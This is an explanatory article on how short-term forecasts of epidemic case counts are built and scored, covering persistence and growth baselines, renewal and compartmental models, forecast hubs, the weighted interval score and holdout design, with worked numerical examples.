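# Short-term forecasting of epidemic case counts: how accuracy is tested and which methods have done best

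## Case counts, horizons and the main kinds of forecasting model

Short-term epidemic forecasting predicts how many new cases of an infectious disease health authorities will report over the next one to four weeks. Public health agencies use these forecasts to time interventions and allocate resources. Organised comparison of forecasting methods is fairly recent. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched FluSight, a yearly influenza forecasting exercise, in 2013. During the COVID-19 pandemic, more than 90 teams produced weekly forecasts of the disease in the United States in a common format. Much of the evidence on which methods work comes from comparing their archived forecasts with the counts later reported.

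### What a reported case count measures

A reported case is a person whose infection a doctor or laboratory has diagnosed and reported to a health authority. People who never take a test are missing from the count. In *Reconstructing the course of the COVID-19 epidemic over 2020 for US states*, Chitwood, Russi and colleagues (2022) used reported cases and deaths to estimate that about 22% of US infections up to 1 January 2021 were reported. The estimated share was about 13% in the median state from March to May 2020, and nationally it fluctuated between 24% and 35% in the last four months of the year. These figures depend on an assumed infection fatality ratio (the share of infections that end in death), and a higher assumed ratio yields a higher share reported. If infections stay level while the reported share doubles, reported cases double too, so a forecast of reported cases is also a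 forecast of testing, not only of transmission.

Case counts also lag infections because incubation, seeking a test, laboratory processing and reporting all take time. The effect on the curve depends on the date assigned to each case. If it is the date of the test or of first symptoms, counts for the latest days are incomplete, and the curve dips at the end even while infections rise. *A renewal-equation approach to estimating Rt and infectious disease case counts* (2025) warns that naive estimates of growth therefore tend to understate how serious an outbreak is. US states mostly used the date of report, which largely avoids the dip but makes the counts depend on office routines. Nash, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data*, examined 13 states and found the lowest counts on Sundays and Mondays and the highest on Thursdays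 and Fridays. Weekly totals remove most of that pattern, which is one reason to forecast weeks instead of days. Authorities also revise past counts, sometimes by adding a backlog of old cases to a single day.

### New cases and running totals

A week's new cases and the cumulative total since the outbreak began carry the same information, but almost any forecast looks accurate when scored on the total. Suppose a region has recorded 100,000 cases, and a forecaster expects 1,000 more next week but only 500 arrive. The forecast of new cases is twice the actual number, while the forecast of the total is 101,000 against an actual 100,500, an error of half a percent.

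Fitting a model to cumulative case counts also makes its results look more certain than they are. In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) simulated 500 outbreaks of 39 weeks at each of three levels of measurement noise, then fitted a standard transmission model to both the raw counts and the running totals. Both fits estimated the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one case infects, fairly well on average. But with cumulative data, the 99% intervals contained the true value only about 25% of the time. Each running total includes every earlier week's count, so an error in one week carries into all later totals, even though the fitting procedure treats the errors as independent. King and colleagues advised modellers never to fit cumulative counts when raw ones are available.

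Some studies still fit models to cumulative case counts. *Insights on United States cumulative measles cases during the 2026 outbreak* reports excellent in-sample fits for measles and attributes them partly to the fact that a cumulative total can only rise. The organisers of the German and Polish forecast hub, which collected COVID-19 forecasts from many teams, concentrated on new weekly counts. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2022) explain in *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* that cumulative figures had almost vanished from public discussion and sometimes differed systematically between data sources.

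### Forecasts, scenarios and horizons

A forecast predicts what will happen, while a scenario projection estimates what would happen under certain conditions, such as a given vaccine uptake or the arrival of a more transmissible variant. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, distinguish the two by how they handle uncertainty. A forecaster who does not know whether schools will close has to include both possibilities in one range of outcomes, whereas a scenario modeller can project each separately without deciding how likely either is. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, whose designs they reviewed, made projections 3 to 24 months ahead. A set of scenarios becomes a forecast if it covers the important uncertainties and each scenario is given a believable probability.

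Scenario projections and forecasts have to be tested differently. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* points out that a scenario projection can miss because the model is wrong or because the assumed conditions never came about, and that its error mixes the two. A forecast does not depend on a scenario in this way, so comparing it directly with the later count is fair. Bracher and colleagues argue that policy changes and new variants limit meaningful case forecasts to rather short horizons, and they focused on one and two weeks ahead.

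The forecast origin is the date on which someone makes a forecast, using no data from after that date. The horizon is the time between the origin and the date being forecast, measured here in weeks. A one-step-ahead forecast predicts the next value in the series, usually next week's count.

Scores for "one week ahead" from different studies are not directly comparable, because the studies time forecasts differently relative to the target week. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes weeks that run from Sunday to Saturday. Any forecast submitted between Tuesday 6 October and Monday 12 October 2020 had the same "1 week ahead" target, the week from 11 to 17 October. A team that submitted on the first day was eleven days from the end of the target week, and a team that submitted on the last day was five days from it. In Germany and Poland,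 teams could use data up to Monday and submit until Tuesday afternoon, so the first two daily counts of the target week were already public. Those two days are a real advantage, even if fewer cases are reported on Sundays and Mondays, as in the US data. Nash and colleagues counted their first forecast week from the day after the last data point, so none of its daily counts were available to the forecaster.

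### From last week's count to next week's

Much of the difference between methods at a one-week horizon is in how much of the latest change they carry forward. If a region reported 640 cases in one week and 800 in the next, a method that carries none of the increase forward predicts 800 for the following week, while one that assumes the same 25% growth predicts 1,000.

A persistence forecast equals the last observed count at every horizon, so if that count is 800, the forecast stays at 800. A usable persistence baseline also needs a range around that value. Cramer and colleagues describe one that sets this range from past week-to-week changes in the series. The German and Polish hub used a negative binomial distribution, which allows counts to vary more than they would by pure chance, and estimated the amount of variation from five recent observations.

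Growth extrapolation assumes that the latest week's growth rate will continue, so it multiplies the last count by the ratio of that count to the one before. If the last two weekly counts were 640 and 800, the ratio is 1.25 and the forecast is 1,000. The version in the German and Polish hub extrapolated only when the last three counts rose or fell in sequence, and otherwise forecast no change from the last count. It would forecast 1,000 after counts of 600, 640 and 800, but 800 after counts of 700, 640 and 800.

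Damped growth falls between the two, keeping only part of the change. Damping is easiest on the logarithmic scale, where multiplying by 1.25 becomes adding a fixed amount. Halving that amount gives a growth factor of √1.25, about 1.118, and a forecast of about 894. If the forecaster halves the added amount again in each later week, the forecasts level off towards 1,000.

| Weeks ahead | Persistence | Growth extrapolation | Growth halved each week |
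|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1,000 | 894 |
| 2 | 800 | 1,250 | 946 |
| 3 | 800 | 1,563 | 972 |
| 4 | 800 | 1,953 | 986 |

One week ahead the methods span 200 cases, and four weeks ahead they span more than 1,100, from the same two observations.

An autoregression contains all three as special cases. It predicts the logarithm of next week's count as a constant plus a weighted sum of the logarithms of recent counts. With a constant of zero, weights of 1 on the latest week and 0 on the week before give persistence, weights of 2 and −1 give growth extrapolation, and weights of 1.5 and −0.5 give growth damped by half. The forecaster estimates the weights from past data instead of choosing them in advance. The logarithm suits epidemics because infections multiply. The county models in *Spatiotemporal prediction of COVID-19 cases using inter- and intra-county proxies* predict the logarithm of one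 plus the number of new cases per 10,000 people, where the one is added to handle weeks with zero cases. The modellers chose this target to reduce skew in the data and to keep county population from dominating the fit, then converted the results back into cases.

Exponential smoothing assumes that the last count is partly noise. It calculates a level, which is a weighted average of the newest count and the value the method had expected for that week. With a previous level of 640, a newest count of 800, equal weights and no trend, the level and the forecast are both 720. This limits the effect of one unusual week, but the forecast lags behind a real rise. To follow a rise, the method adds a trend, which it updates in the same way from the latest change in the level. The forecast is then the level plus the trend times the number of weeks ahead. *Data analytics to evaluate the impact of infectious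 disease on economy* sets out these equations with a further factor for seasonal patterns. If the newest data receive all the weight, the forecast for next week is 800 plus 160, or 960. Growth extrapolation gives 1,000 because it multiplies by 1.25 each week instead of adding 160. *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19* applied exponential smoothing early in the pandemic, using cumulative worldwide totals for each day from 22 January to 11 March 2020.

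### Models of transmission

The methods so far would work as well on sales figures. A renewal model uses the fact that people catch an infection from other people. Its equation, as Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022), in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, write it, is

expected new cases today = R × (w₁ × cases 1 day ago + w₂ × cases 2 days ago + …)

where R is the reproduction number and each w is the probability that a case takes that many days to infect the next person. The weights together form the generation time distribution. In practice modellers often substitute the serial interval, the time between the first symptoms of a case and those of the person whom that case infects, because it is easier to observe.

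If every generation lasts exactly one week, the equation gives all the weight to last week's cases and reduces to next week's count = R × last week's count. The rise from 640 to 800 cases implies an R of 1.25, and 1.25 times 800 is 1,000, the same forecast as growth extrapolation. Assuming a shorter generation changes R but not the forecast. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* gives the formula R = e^(rT) for equal generation intervals, where r is the growth rate and T the interval. With the average serial interval of 4.8 days that Nash and colleagues used for COVID-19, growth of 25% a week corresponds to an R of about 1.17, and if that growth continues, the forecast for next week is still 1,000 cases. When Parag and colleagues assumed a mean generation time one third too short in a simulated Ebola epidemic, their estimates of R were wrong,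 but the growth rates calculated from them were mostly stable.

Over the next week, a renewal model with constant R mostly extrapolates recent growth, averaging over recent days in an epidemiologically informed way. Nash and colleagues estimate R from the last 10 days, hold it constant, and simulate 10,000 possible paths for the next 28 days to give a range of forecasts. *A simple approach to measure transmissibility and forecast incidence* (Nouvellet, Cori and colleagues, 2018) proposed such a model as a natural null model, a simple standard for judging more elaborate ones. Its weak point is the constant R, because people change their behaviour and governments change the rules. *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes* (Green, Overton and colleagues, 2026) instead lets R fall along an S-shaped curve. This is meant for outbreaks such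 as mpox, where the people with the most partners tend to be infected early and are then no longer susceptible.

Compartmental models build in a slowdown in epidemic growth as fewer people remain susceptible. The simplest, the SIR model, divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and resistant (R, not to be confused with the reproduction number). In *The challenges of modeling and forecasting the spread of COVID-19* (Bertozzi, Franco and colleagues, 2020), new infections occur at the rate βIS/N and recoveries at the rate γI, so the number infected changes at the rate βIS/N − γI. At the start, when nearly everyone is susceptible, the reproduction number is β/γ. It then falls in proportion to the susceptible share, and the number infected peaks when it reaches 1. Versions with an extra "exposed" compartment allow for the delay before an infected person becomes infectious.

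Over one week, accounting for the depletion of susceptible people usually changes the forecast little. If the 800 cases in the example are 22% of all infections in a city of one million where almost everyone is still susceptible, about 3,600 people leave the susceptible pool. That is 0.36% of the city, and it lowers the forecast from 1,000 to roughly 996. Depletion matters over months, or late in a large wave. Modellers also choose compartments because they can add vaccination, variants or restrictions, provided they can estimate the added quantities. Bertozzi and colleagues connect compartmental models to the renewal approach by showing that a branching process, which is a random version of the renewal equation, approximates the SIR model while infections are few relative to the population.

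Researchers do not always classify the same model the same way. Bracher and colleagues list USC-SIkJalpha, a model from the University of Southern California, among the compartment models. *Learning from the past*, a study of forecasting methods for COVID-19 incidence, groups it with models that use the renewal equation. Any finding that one type of model beats another therefore depends partly on how the models were classified.

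### Machine learning and ensembles

Machine learning models, like autoregressions, predict next week's count from recent counts and other data, but they don't assume a fixed form for the relationship. An algorithm searches for a function that closely reproduces past outcomes, usually across many places at once. The county models in *Spatiotemporal prediction of COVID-19 cases* used proxies for contact between people within and between counties as the other data. A flexible function can capture relationships that no epidemiologist specified, but it can also fit chance patterns in past data, and a single epidemic has few separate waves on which to check for this.

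An ensemble combines the forecasts of several models, whatever their type. If three models forecast 800, 894 and 1,000 cases, the mean is 898 and the median is 894. If a software error leads a fourth team to submit 8,000, the mean rises to about 2,674 but the median only to 947. Bracher and colleagues named the median ensemble as their main method in advance for this reason. They also built a mean ensemble and one that weighted each model in inverse proportion to its recent error score.

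Each model's forecast is a probability distribution, which teams express as quantiles. If a model's 90% quantile is 1,200, the model gives a 90% probability that the count will be 1,200 or lower. The ensemble combines these forecasts by taking the median of the models' quantiles at each level. The range between the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles is a 95% prediction interval.

### What a forecast hub collects

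A forecast hub gathers such distributions from many teams in one format before anyone knows the outcome. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched in April 2020, is the largest of the COVID-19 collections. Each row of a submitted file gives the forecast date, the outcome and horizon, the last day of the target week, the place, the quantile level and the predicted value. Teams could supply 23 quantiles for deaths and hospital admissions but at most seven for cases, a compromise that let the hub accept case forecasts for more than 3,000 counties, up to eight weeks ahead. By May 2022 the archive held over 92 million predictions from 110 models. Each week, a median of 30 teams forecast cases with their main model. The CDC began publishing summaries of the hub's forecasts in April 2020 but stopped publishing the case forecasts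 in December 2021 because of their low reliability.

The German and Polish hub was much smaller. Of the 15 models that contributed in early 2021, seven were compartment models, four used growth rates or the renewal equation, two simulated individual people, one pooled human judgement, and one was an ensemble. None used data on people's movements, and only four explicitly allowed for more than one variant of the virus, at a time when the Alpha variant was replacing the earlier strain.

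Other diseases now have their own hubs. Kerr, Borchering and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*, count nearly two dozen modelling hubs that use their shared software. FluSight has used it since the 2023–2024 season. Organisers define the target, places and horizons before each round opens, and store the observed values alongside the forecasts so they can be compared later.

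Time stamps make these archives useful as evidence because they show what each team predicted before the count came in. The US hub required teams to submit within two days of the forecast date. It accepted occasional late files until January 2021, and afterwards made exceptions only for software bugs and for new teams with public proof of when they had made their earlier forecasts. Anyone can check what a team predicted, but the hub did not store the models' code, so how much a reader can learn about a method depends on the team. The hub required a brief description and the address of a website with more about the model, and it encouraged teams to add a longer account, a citation or a link to their code.

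## How a forecast is scored and what it is compared with

Once the count for a target week is reported, anyone can score the archived forecasts against it. The choice of score matters because a model can rank high on one and low on another. Suppose the region in the earlier example, which reported 640 cases one week and 800 the next, reports 1,200 the week after. A growth forecast had a median of 1,000, a 50% interval from 900 to 1,100 and a 95% interval from 700 to 1,400. A persistence forecast had a median of 800, a 50% interval from 700 to 900 and a 95% interval from 400 to 1,200. Both medians were too low.

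### Absolute and percentage error

The absolute error is |y − m|, the distance between the outcome y and the forecast's central value m. It is 200 cases for the growth forecast and 400 for persistence. Averaging it over many weeks and places gives the mean absolute error (MAE). A forecaster who expects this score does best to report the median, because raising the central value by one case reduces the error by one if the outcome lies above it and increases the error by one if the outcome lies below. The expected error is therefore smallest when the two are equally likely.

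The largest places and the busiest weeks count most in an average of absolute errors. A 5% miss on 40,000 cases adds 2,000 to the sum, while a 50% miss on 200 cases adds 100. Percentage error, |y − m| / y, puts places of every size on one scale. It is 17% for the growth forecast and 33% for persistence. Its average, the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), is popular because it is easy to explain.

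MAPE favours low forecasts. Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, point out that an underforecast can never miss by more than 100%, while an overforecast can miss by any amount. Suppose a forecaster believes that next week's count will be either 500 or 1,000, with equal probability. The expected percentage error is 25% for a forecast of 500 and rises steadily to 50% for a forecast of 1,000. The expected absolute error is 250 for every forecast in that range, so a forecaster scored on absolute error has no reason to prefer the low end.

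Even good forecasts also have large percentage errors when counts are small. Tichy and colleagues, who work for a retail forecasting company, note that an average error of 70% of sales can be excellent for a product that sells about one unit a day, while 20% is disappointing for one that sells 100. Likewise, a percentage error that is excellent for a village can be disappointing for a city. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, advise caution with MAPE and defend the extra weight that absolute error gives to large counts. In their example, forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, but a percentage score treats both errors as equal.

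### Interval coverage

Neither error uses the forecast's intervals. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside intervals of a given level. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of disease forecasting with wastewater data, uses the usual labels, calling a model overconfident if its coverage is below the stated level and underconfident if it is above. In the example, both 50% intervals missed the outcome and both 95% intervals contained it, though the persistence interval only just did. One week is weak evidence of calibration, since a well-calibrated 50% interval misses half the time.

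Coverage over many weeks can reveal overconfidence, but it is a poor way to rank models. A forecaster could reach exactly 95% with useless forecasts, by giving an interval from zero to a billion in 19 weeks out of 20 and an impossible one in the twentieth. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) reports coverage for 28 models of weekly US deaths. One model's 95% intervals contained the outcome 87% of the time, about as often as the persistence baseline's (88%), yet its average error on the hub's main score was more than three times the baseline's. USC-SIkJalpha's intervals contained only 52% of outcomes, but its error was a quarter below the baseline's because its central values were good.

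### The weighted interval score

The hub's main score is the weighted interval score (WIS), which combines the central value, the width of the intervals and their misses. It starts from a score for a single interval. For an interval from l to u with a stated probability of 1 − α,

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × d

where d is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the outcome lies inside. Here α is 0.5 for a 50% interval and 0.05 for a 95% interval, so each case of a miss costs 4 points on the 50% interval and 40 on the 95% interval. A forecast with K intervals and median m then scores

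WIS = (|y − m| + α₁ × interval score₁ + … + α_K × interval score_K) / (2K + 1)

Lower is better. The example has two intervals, so the divisor is 5.

| | Growth forecast | Persistence forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error of the median | 200 | 400 |
| 50% interval score | 200 + 4 × 100 = 600 | 200 + 4 × 300 = 1,400 |
| … multiplied by 0.5 | 300 | 700 |
| 95% interval score | 700 | 800 |
| … multiplied by 0.05 | 35 | 40 |
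| Sum | 535 | 1,140 |
| WIS | 107 | 228 |

The growth forecast's WIS is 0.47 times that of persistence. The WIS is the sum of penalties for spread, underprediction and overprediction. Spread adds 27 to the growth forecast's score and 28 to that of persistence, while underprediction adds 80 and 200, respectively. The two forecasts had about the same spread, and almost all of the difference in score comes from how far each was below the outcome.

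For a forecast that is a single number, the WIS equals the absolute error. A forecast of 1,000 with no range would have scored 200, while the growth forecast scored 107, so including a range nearly halved the penalty. If the outcome had been 1,010, the single number would have scored 10 and the growth forecast 29. Wide intervals add a penalty every week, but they lower the overall score in weeks when the forecast is far off.

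Bracher, Ray and colleagues applied this split to one-week-ahead forecasts of influenza-like illness from the 2016/2017 FluSight season. The KCDE and SARIMA models gave intervals of similar width, but SARIMA's missed more often and by more, so its average WIS was 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.25 for KCDE. KCDE looked worse by coverage alone, because its 80% intervals contained every outcome, while SARIMA's contained 88%.

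WIS values from different studies are comparable only if the formula and the set of intervals match. An early version of the preprint by Bracher, Ray and colleagues weighted the terms differently and divided by K + 1, which would give the growth forecast a WIS of 122.5 instead of 107. The number of intervals can also differ within one hub, as in the US hub, which uses three for cases (from seven quantiles) and eleven for deaths (from 23 quantiles).

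### What makes a score proper

A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected result by reporting what they believe. Formally, if outcomes follow the distribution F, no other forecast distribution can have a better expected score than F (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023, *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*). The score is strictly proper if every other distribution has a worse expected score.

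The WIS can also be written as the average of a penalty on each quantile, which shows why it is proper. For the quantile at level τ, the penalty is 2τ for each case by which the outcome exceeds the quantile and 2(1 − τ) for each case by which it falls short. The penalties on the growth forecast's five quantiles are 25, 150, 200, 150 and 10, which average 107 again. At the 75% quantile, the penalty is 1.5 for each case too low and 0.5 for each case too high. Forecasters therefore minimize their expected penalty by putting this quantile where they believe the outcome is three times as likely to fall below it as above it, which is their own 75% quantile. Exaggerating or hiding uncertainty makes the expected score worse.

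Until the 2018/2019 season, FluSight's official score was improper. It was a version of the logarithmic score that counted probability near the outcome as if it were on the outcome. The plain logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is proper but is negative infinity if that probability was zero. FluSight cut it off at −10, which made that score improper too. Transforming a proper score can also make it improper. When Bosse and colleagues simulated outcomes from a known distribution and took the logarithm of each score, a forecast about 10% narrower than the true distribution scored best. Scoring only the peak weeks causes a similar problem, because the outcomes determine which weeks are scored.

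Proper scores can still disagree about which forecast is better. Bracher, Ray and colleagues compared two forecasts for an outcome of 190, one with mean 60 and a wide spread and the other with mean 80 and a narrower spread. The wide forecast had the better logarithmic score because it gave slightly more probability to so extreme a value. The forecast with mean 80 had the better WIS (87.8 against 103.9) because its quantiles were closer to 190. If the outcome were the number of hospital beds needed, a planner preparing for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds with the forecast with mean 80 and 118 with the other, so the forecast with the better WIS was more useful. The WIS was also more practical for hubs, since calculating a logarithmic score from a handful of quantiles requires guessing the shape of the tails.

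Across 26 FluSight models from 2016/2017, the weighted interval score (WIS) agreed only moderately with the logarithmic score, partly because two models had accurate central values but far too little probability in their tails. The same three models came out best on every score that Bracher, Ray and colleagues compared.

### Why one-step forecasts look accurate on a chart

Many papers plot the observed counts and the one-step-ahead forecasts as two lines that lie almost on top of each other. A persistence forecast also gives nearly overlapping lines, because it is the observed curve shifted one week to the right, and a one-week shift is hard to see on a chart covering two years.

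A forecast can also correlate highly with the outcome without ever predicting a rise or a fall. Suppose weekly cases follow a sine wave, rising from 200 to 1,800 over ten weeks, falling back over the next ten, and repeating. A persistence forecast, which predicts that each week's count will equal the previous week's, has a correlation of 0.95 with the actual counts, but it misses by an average of 160 cases a week.

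The weakness of persistence shows when forecasts are compared on how well they predict change. Each persistence forecast is a flat line over its whole horizon, so its correlation with the later trend is undefined, as *EINNs* (2022) reports in a comparison of US COVID-19 forecasts. In the same comparison, an autoregression had a trend correlation of 0.03 and a regression with additional data had −0.18. A reader who has only the chart can look at the turning points, where a forecast that merely follows the data turns a week late. Scoring the method against persistence on the same weeks is a better check.

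### Scoring on the logarithmic scale

Epidemics grow by multiplication, so Bosse and colleagues argue for taking the logarithm of both the forecast and the outcome before scoring. The absolute error becomes |log m − log y|, which is 0.182 for the growth forecast and 0.405 for persistence. These values are close to relative errors, since the growth forecast missed by 200, or 18% of the midpoint between forecast and outcome, and persistence missed by 40% of its midpoint.

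Errors on the log scale are also errors in the growth rate. Cases grew by log(1,200/800) = 0.405. The growth forecast implied 0.223, which was too low by 0.182. Persistence implied no growth, so its error was 0.405. For the full forecasts, the WIS on the log scale is 0.098 for growth and 0.232 for persistence, a ratio of 0.42 instead of 0.47.

Scoring on the natural scale favours forecasters who underestimate growth over those who overestimate it by the same factor. If cases stay at 800, a forecaster who expected them to halve misses by 400, and one who expected them to double misses by 800. On the log scale, both miss by 0.69.

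Scoring on the log scale instead of the natural scale also changes which weeks affect the score most. If cases fall from 10,000 to 8,000 after a peak in one place and double from 100 to 200 at the start of a wave in another, persistence forecasts have absolute errors of 2,000 and 100, but log errors of 0.22 and 0.69. Bosse and colleagues saw this pattern in the European hub's ensemble forecasts for Germany. On the natural scale, overshooting at the May 2022 peak added a lot to the score, while missing the July 2021 upturn added little. The log scale gave more weight to the missed upturn. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, note that MAE and WIS on the natural scale reward models that capture the peak.

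The choice of scale also changes how much each place counts in the average. In the European data, a one-week-ahead case forecast ten times as large had a WIS about 7.5 times as large on the natural scale, so populous countries dominated the average. On the log scale, WIS almost stopped depending on the size of the forecast, though forecasts of small counts scored slightly worse than forecasts of large ones.

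Zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every count before taking logarithms. This hardly affects counts above 5. The choice of 1 matters, because adding 0.001 would have given the smallest countries the largest weight, and adding a very large number would in effect bring back the natural scale.

To see whether any of this changed the conclusions, they rescored seven models that had regularly forecast cases and deaths for 32 European countries between March 2021 and December 2022. The order of the models stayed mostly the same for a single forecast target but changed considerably when scores were averaged over many weeks and countries. The hub's ensemble ranked first on both scales. The ILM-EKF model did better on the log scale because much of its penalty on the natural scale came from overshooting. The persistence baseline did worse because it often gave substantial probability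 to zero cases, and a range that reaches down to zero is very wide in relative terms. Dividing a model's score by this baseline's score will therefore make the model look better on the log scale, even if the model itself has not improved.

The right scale depends on the decision. Bracher, Ray and colleagues defend the natural scale because people who have to supply tests or beds care about absolute numbers. The log scale is better for judging which method anticipates growth. Bosse and colleagues recommend reporting both. The standard hub scores use the natural scale, so on their own they mostly reflect accuracy in large places when case counts are highest.

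### How baselines are built

A weighted interval score (WIS) of 107 cases can be judged good or bad only by comparing it with the score of another forecast for the same weeks. Forecasting hubs compare against a simple reference model, usually persistence, which predicts that the latest count will continue and puts a range around it.

The US hub created its baseline in May 2020, and CMU Delphi's *cdc_baseline_forecaster* (2025) is software that reproduces it. The baseline sets the forecast range from past week-to-week changes, separately for each place. *fit_quantile_baseline*, another baseline program, pools each change with its negative. If past changes were +160, +100, −20 and −60, the pool also includes −160, −100, +20 and +60. Because the pool is symmetric, the median forecast stays at the last count even when cases have been rising steadily. For longer horizons, Delphi's software adds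 up several shuffled changes, which widens the range. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, a 2026 study of West Nile virus, used the same baseline and cut the range off at zero to prevent negative counts.

The baseline in the German and Polish hub had the same median but a different range. According to *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, the range did not widen at longer horizons. Errors grow with the horizon, so a range wide enough for one week ahead is likely to be too narrow for four, which makes the baseline easier to beat. The organisers had specified only this baseline in advance. They later added the growth extrapolation and exponential smoothing models because they wanted comparisons that were simple but not completely naive.

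In the numerical example, the growth forecast did better than persistence, with a ratio of 0.47. But its median of 1,000 is exactly what growth extrapolation gives, so its ratio against an extrapolation baseline with the same intervals would be 1. The ratio also depends on the week being forecast. If cases had stayed at 800, the growth forecast would again have scored 107 but persistence only 28, a ratio of 3.8.

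### Relative WIS when teams miss weeks

Teams join late, skip weeks or leave out some places, so their simple average scores cover different weeks and places. A team that submits only in quiet weeks will have a low average WIS whatever its skill. Hubs correct for this by comparing models in pairs. *Modelling the COVID-19 epidemic and the vaccination campaign in Italy* (2021) describes the procedure as a tournament.

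For each pair of models, the evaluator takes the forecasts that both made and divides one model's average WIS on them by the other's. A model's relative skill is the geometric mean of its M ratios (their product, raised to the power 1/M). Dividing this by the baseline's relative skill gives the relative WIS, so the baseline's relative WIS is always 1. The following example has two weeks and two models, one of which made no forecasts for the surge.

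| | WIS, quiet week | WIS, surge week | Simple average | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 200 | 110 | 1.00 |
| Model A | 16 | 120 | 68 | 0.67 |
| Model B | 18 | no forecast | 18 | 0.83 |

Model B's simple average is far better than Model A's, but A wins the pairwise comparison, which covers only the quiet week, when A scored 16 and B scored 18. In the German and Polish hub, Bracher and colleagues used a harsher rule, giving a missing forecast the worst score of any model that week. That would raise Model B's average to 109, just below the baseline. The rule rarely applied because few teams there missed weeks.

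The US ensemble had a relative WIS of 0.61 for deaths, which Cramer, Ray and colleagues interpret as 39% less error than the baseline after adjusting for the difficulty of the forecasts made. The adjustment in effect assumes that Model B would have done as well relative to other models in the surge as it did in the quiet week, but nobody knows whether it would have. Evaluators therefore require a minimum number of forecasts. In the US death evaluation, changing those thresholds had little effect on the relative WIS values or the rankings.

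Small differences in score are weak evidence that one method is better than another. *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) reports a relative WIS of 0.98 and a relative MAE of 1.03 for its model in Italy's influenza hub, so the model did better than the baseline on the first measure and worse on the second. The Diebold-Mariano test is a standard statistical test for comparing two forecasters, but it has no widely accepted extension to many related places and horizons. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* used no formal test because it is unclear how best to apply one across many models.

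### How much the choice of baseline matters

According to the European evaluation, the right baseline for an epidemic "is not obvious", so practice varies. *EpiFlow* divides by the score of an autoregressive model instead of persistence, so a relative WIS of 1 in that paper means matching the autoregressive model, while in a hub it means matching persistence.

*Mind the Baseline*, a preprint of August 2025, set out criteria for a suitable baseline and evaluated ten baseline models on forecasts from COVID-19 and influenza hubs. For the same influenza forecasts and outcomes, the proportion of submitted models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on which baseline was used. A claim such as "most models beat the baseline" can therefore be true or false depending on the choice of baseline, which many papers describe in only one sentence. Stapper (2025) deposited the study's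 code and data through the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine as *Baselines_Application_Data*.

No baseline in the study met all the criteria. Baselines with well-calibrated intervals, which contained the observed count about as often as stated, did not necessarily forecast well. An organiser who picks a baseline for its calibration may get one that is too easy to beat.

Some baselines also produced substantially different rankings of the submitted models. This can happen when models cover different weeks and places, because each model's average is then divided by the baseline's average on a different set of tasks. If all models covered the same tasks, every average would be divided by the same number and the order would not change. Pairwise comparison reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the baseline is itself one of the models being compared.

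*Mind the Baseline* recommends choosing baselines more carefully and suggests ways to make evaluations fairer when no ideal baseline exists. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, the EPIFORGE guidelines of 2020, had already asked authors to compare their forecasts with a benchmark where possible and to justify the choice. The guidelines suggest simple models such as an autoregression or a seasonal average, but ask for a comparison with a published model instead if one has already clearly improved on those.

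## Which weeks are held out, and what the forecaster was allowed to know

A method's score also depends on which weeks the evaluator scores and what data the forecaster had. For a forecast in a hub archive, the submission date largely determines what data were available. Papers that propose a new method usually test it on old data instead. The researcher takes a finished series, hides some of the weeks, called the holdout, and computes retrospective forecasts for them. The test means little if information about the holdout reaches the method.

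The examples below use one made-up wave of twelve weekly counts: 100, 150, 225, 340, 500, 600, 580, 450, 320, 230, 200 and 190.

### Single splits and rolling origins

In a single split, the researcher fits the method to the early weeks and forecasts all the later ones from one forecast origin. Suppose the origin is the end of week 5. Persistence forecasts 500 for each of weeks 6, 7 and 8 and misses by 100, 80 and 50. Growth extrapolation multiplies the count by 500/340 each week, forecasting 735, 1,081 and 1,590 and missing by 135, 501 and 1,140. Its average error of 592 comes mostly from the forecast three weeks ahead, and only one of the three forecasts is for one week ahead.

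*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), a review of testing methods, criticises single splits because each series gives only one forecast per horizon, the average mixes horizons that behave differently, and the errors may reflect a pattern that occurred only in the test period.

Rolling-origin evaluation avoids the first two problems. The researcher fits the method to weeks 1 to 5, forecasts week 6 and records the error, then adds week 6 to the training data, forecasts week 7, and continues to the last week. Every error has the same horizon, and each origin gives one error. At each step the researcher can refit the method or feed the new count into the version already fitted. Researchers usually refit simple statistical models at every step, but they often give large machine learning models only the new inputs and retrain them occasionally.

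As the origin moves forward, the training window can grow or stay the same length. At the end of week 8, a growing window contains weeks 1 to 8, and a fixed three-week window contains weeks 6 to 8. Suppose the method multiplies the latest count by the average weekly growth factor in its window. Over the growing window, cases rose from 100 to 450 in seven steps, which gives a factor of 1.24 and a forecast of 558 for week 9. The fixed window gives a factor of 0.87 and a forecast of 390. The actual count was 320, so including the older weeks made the forecast worse in this case.

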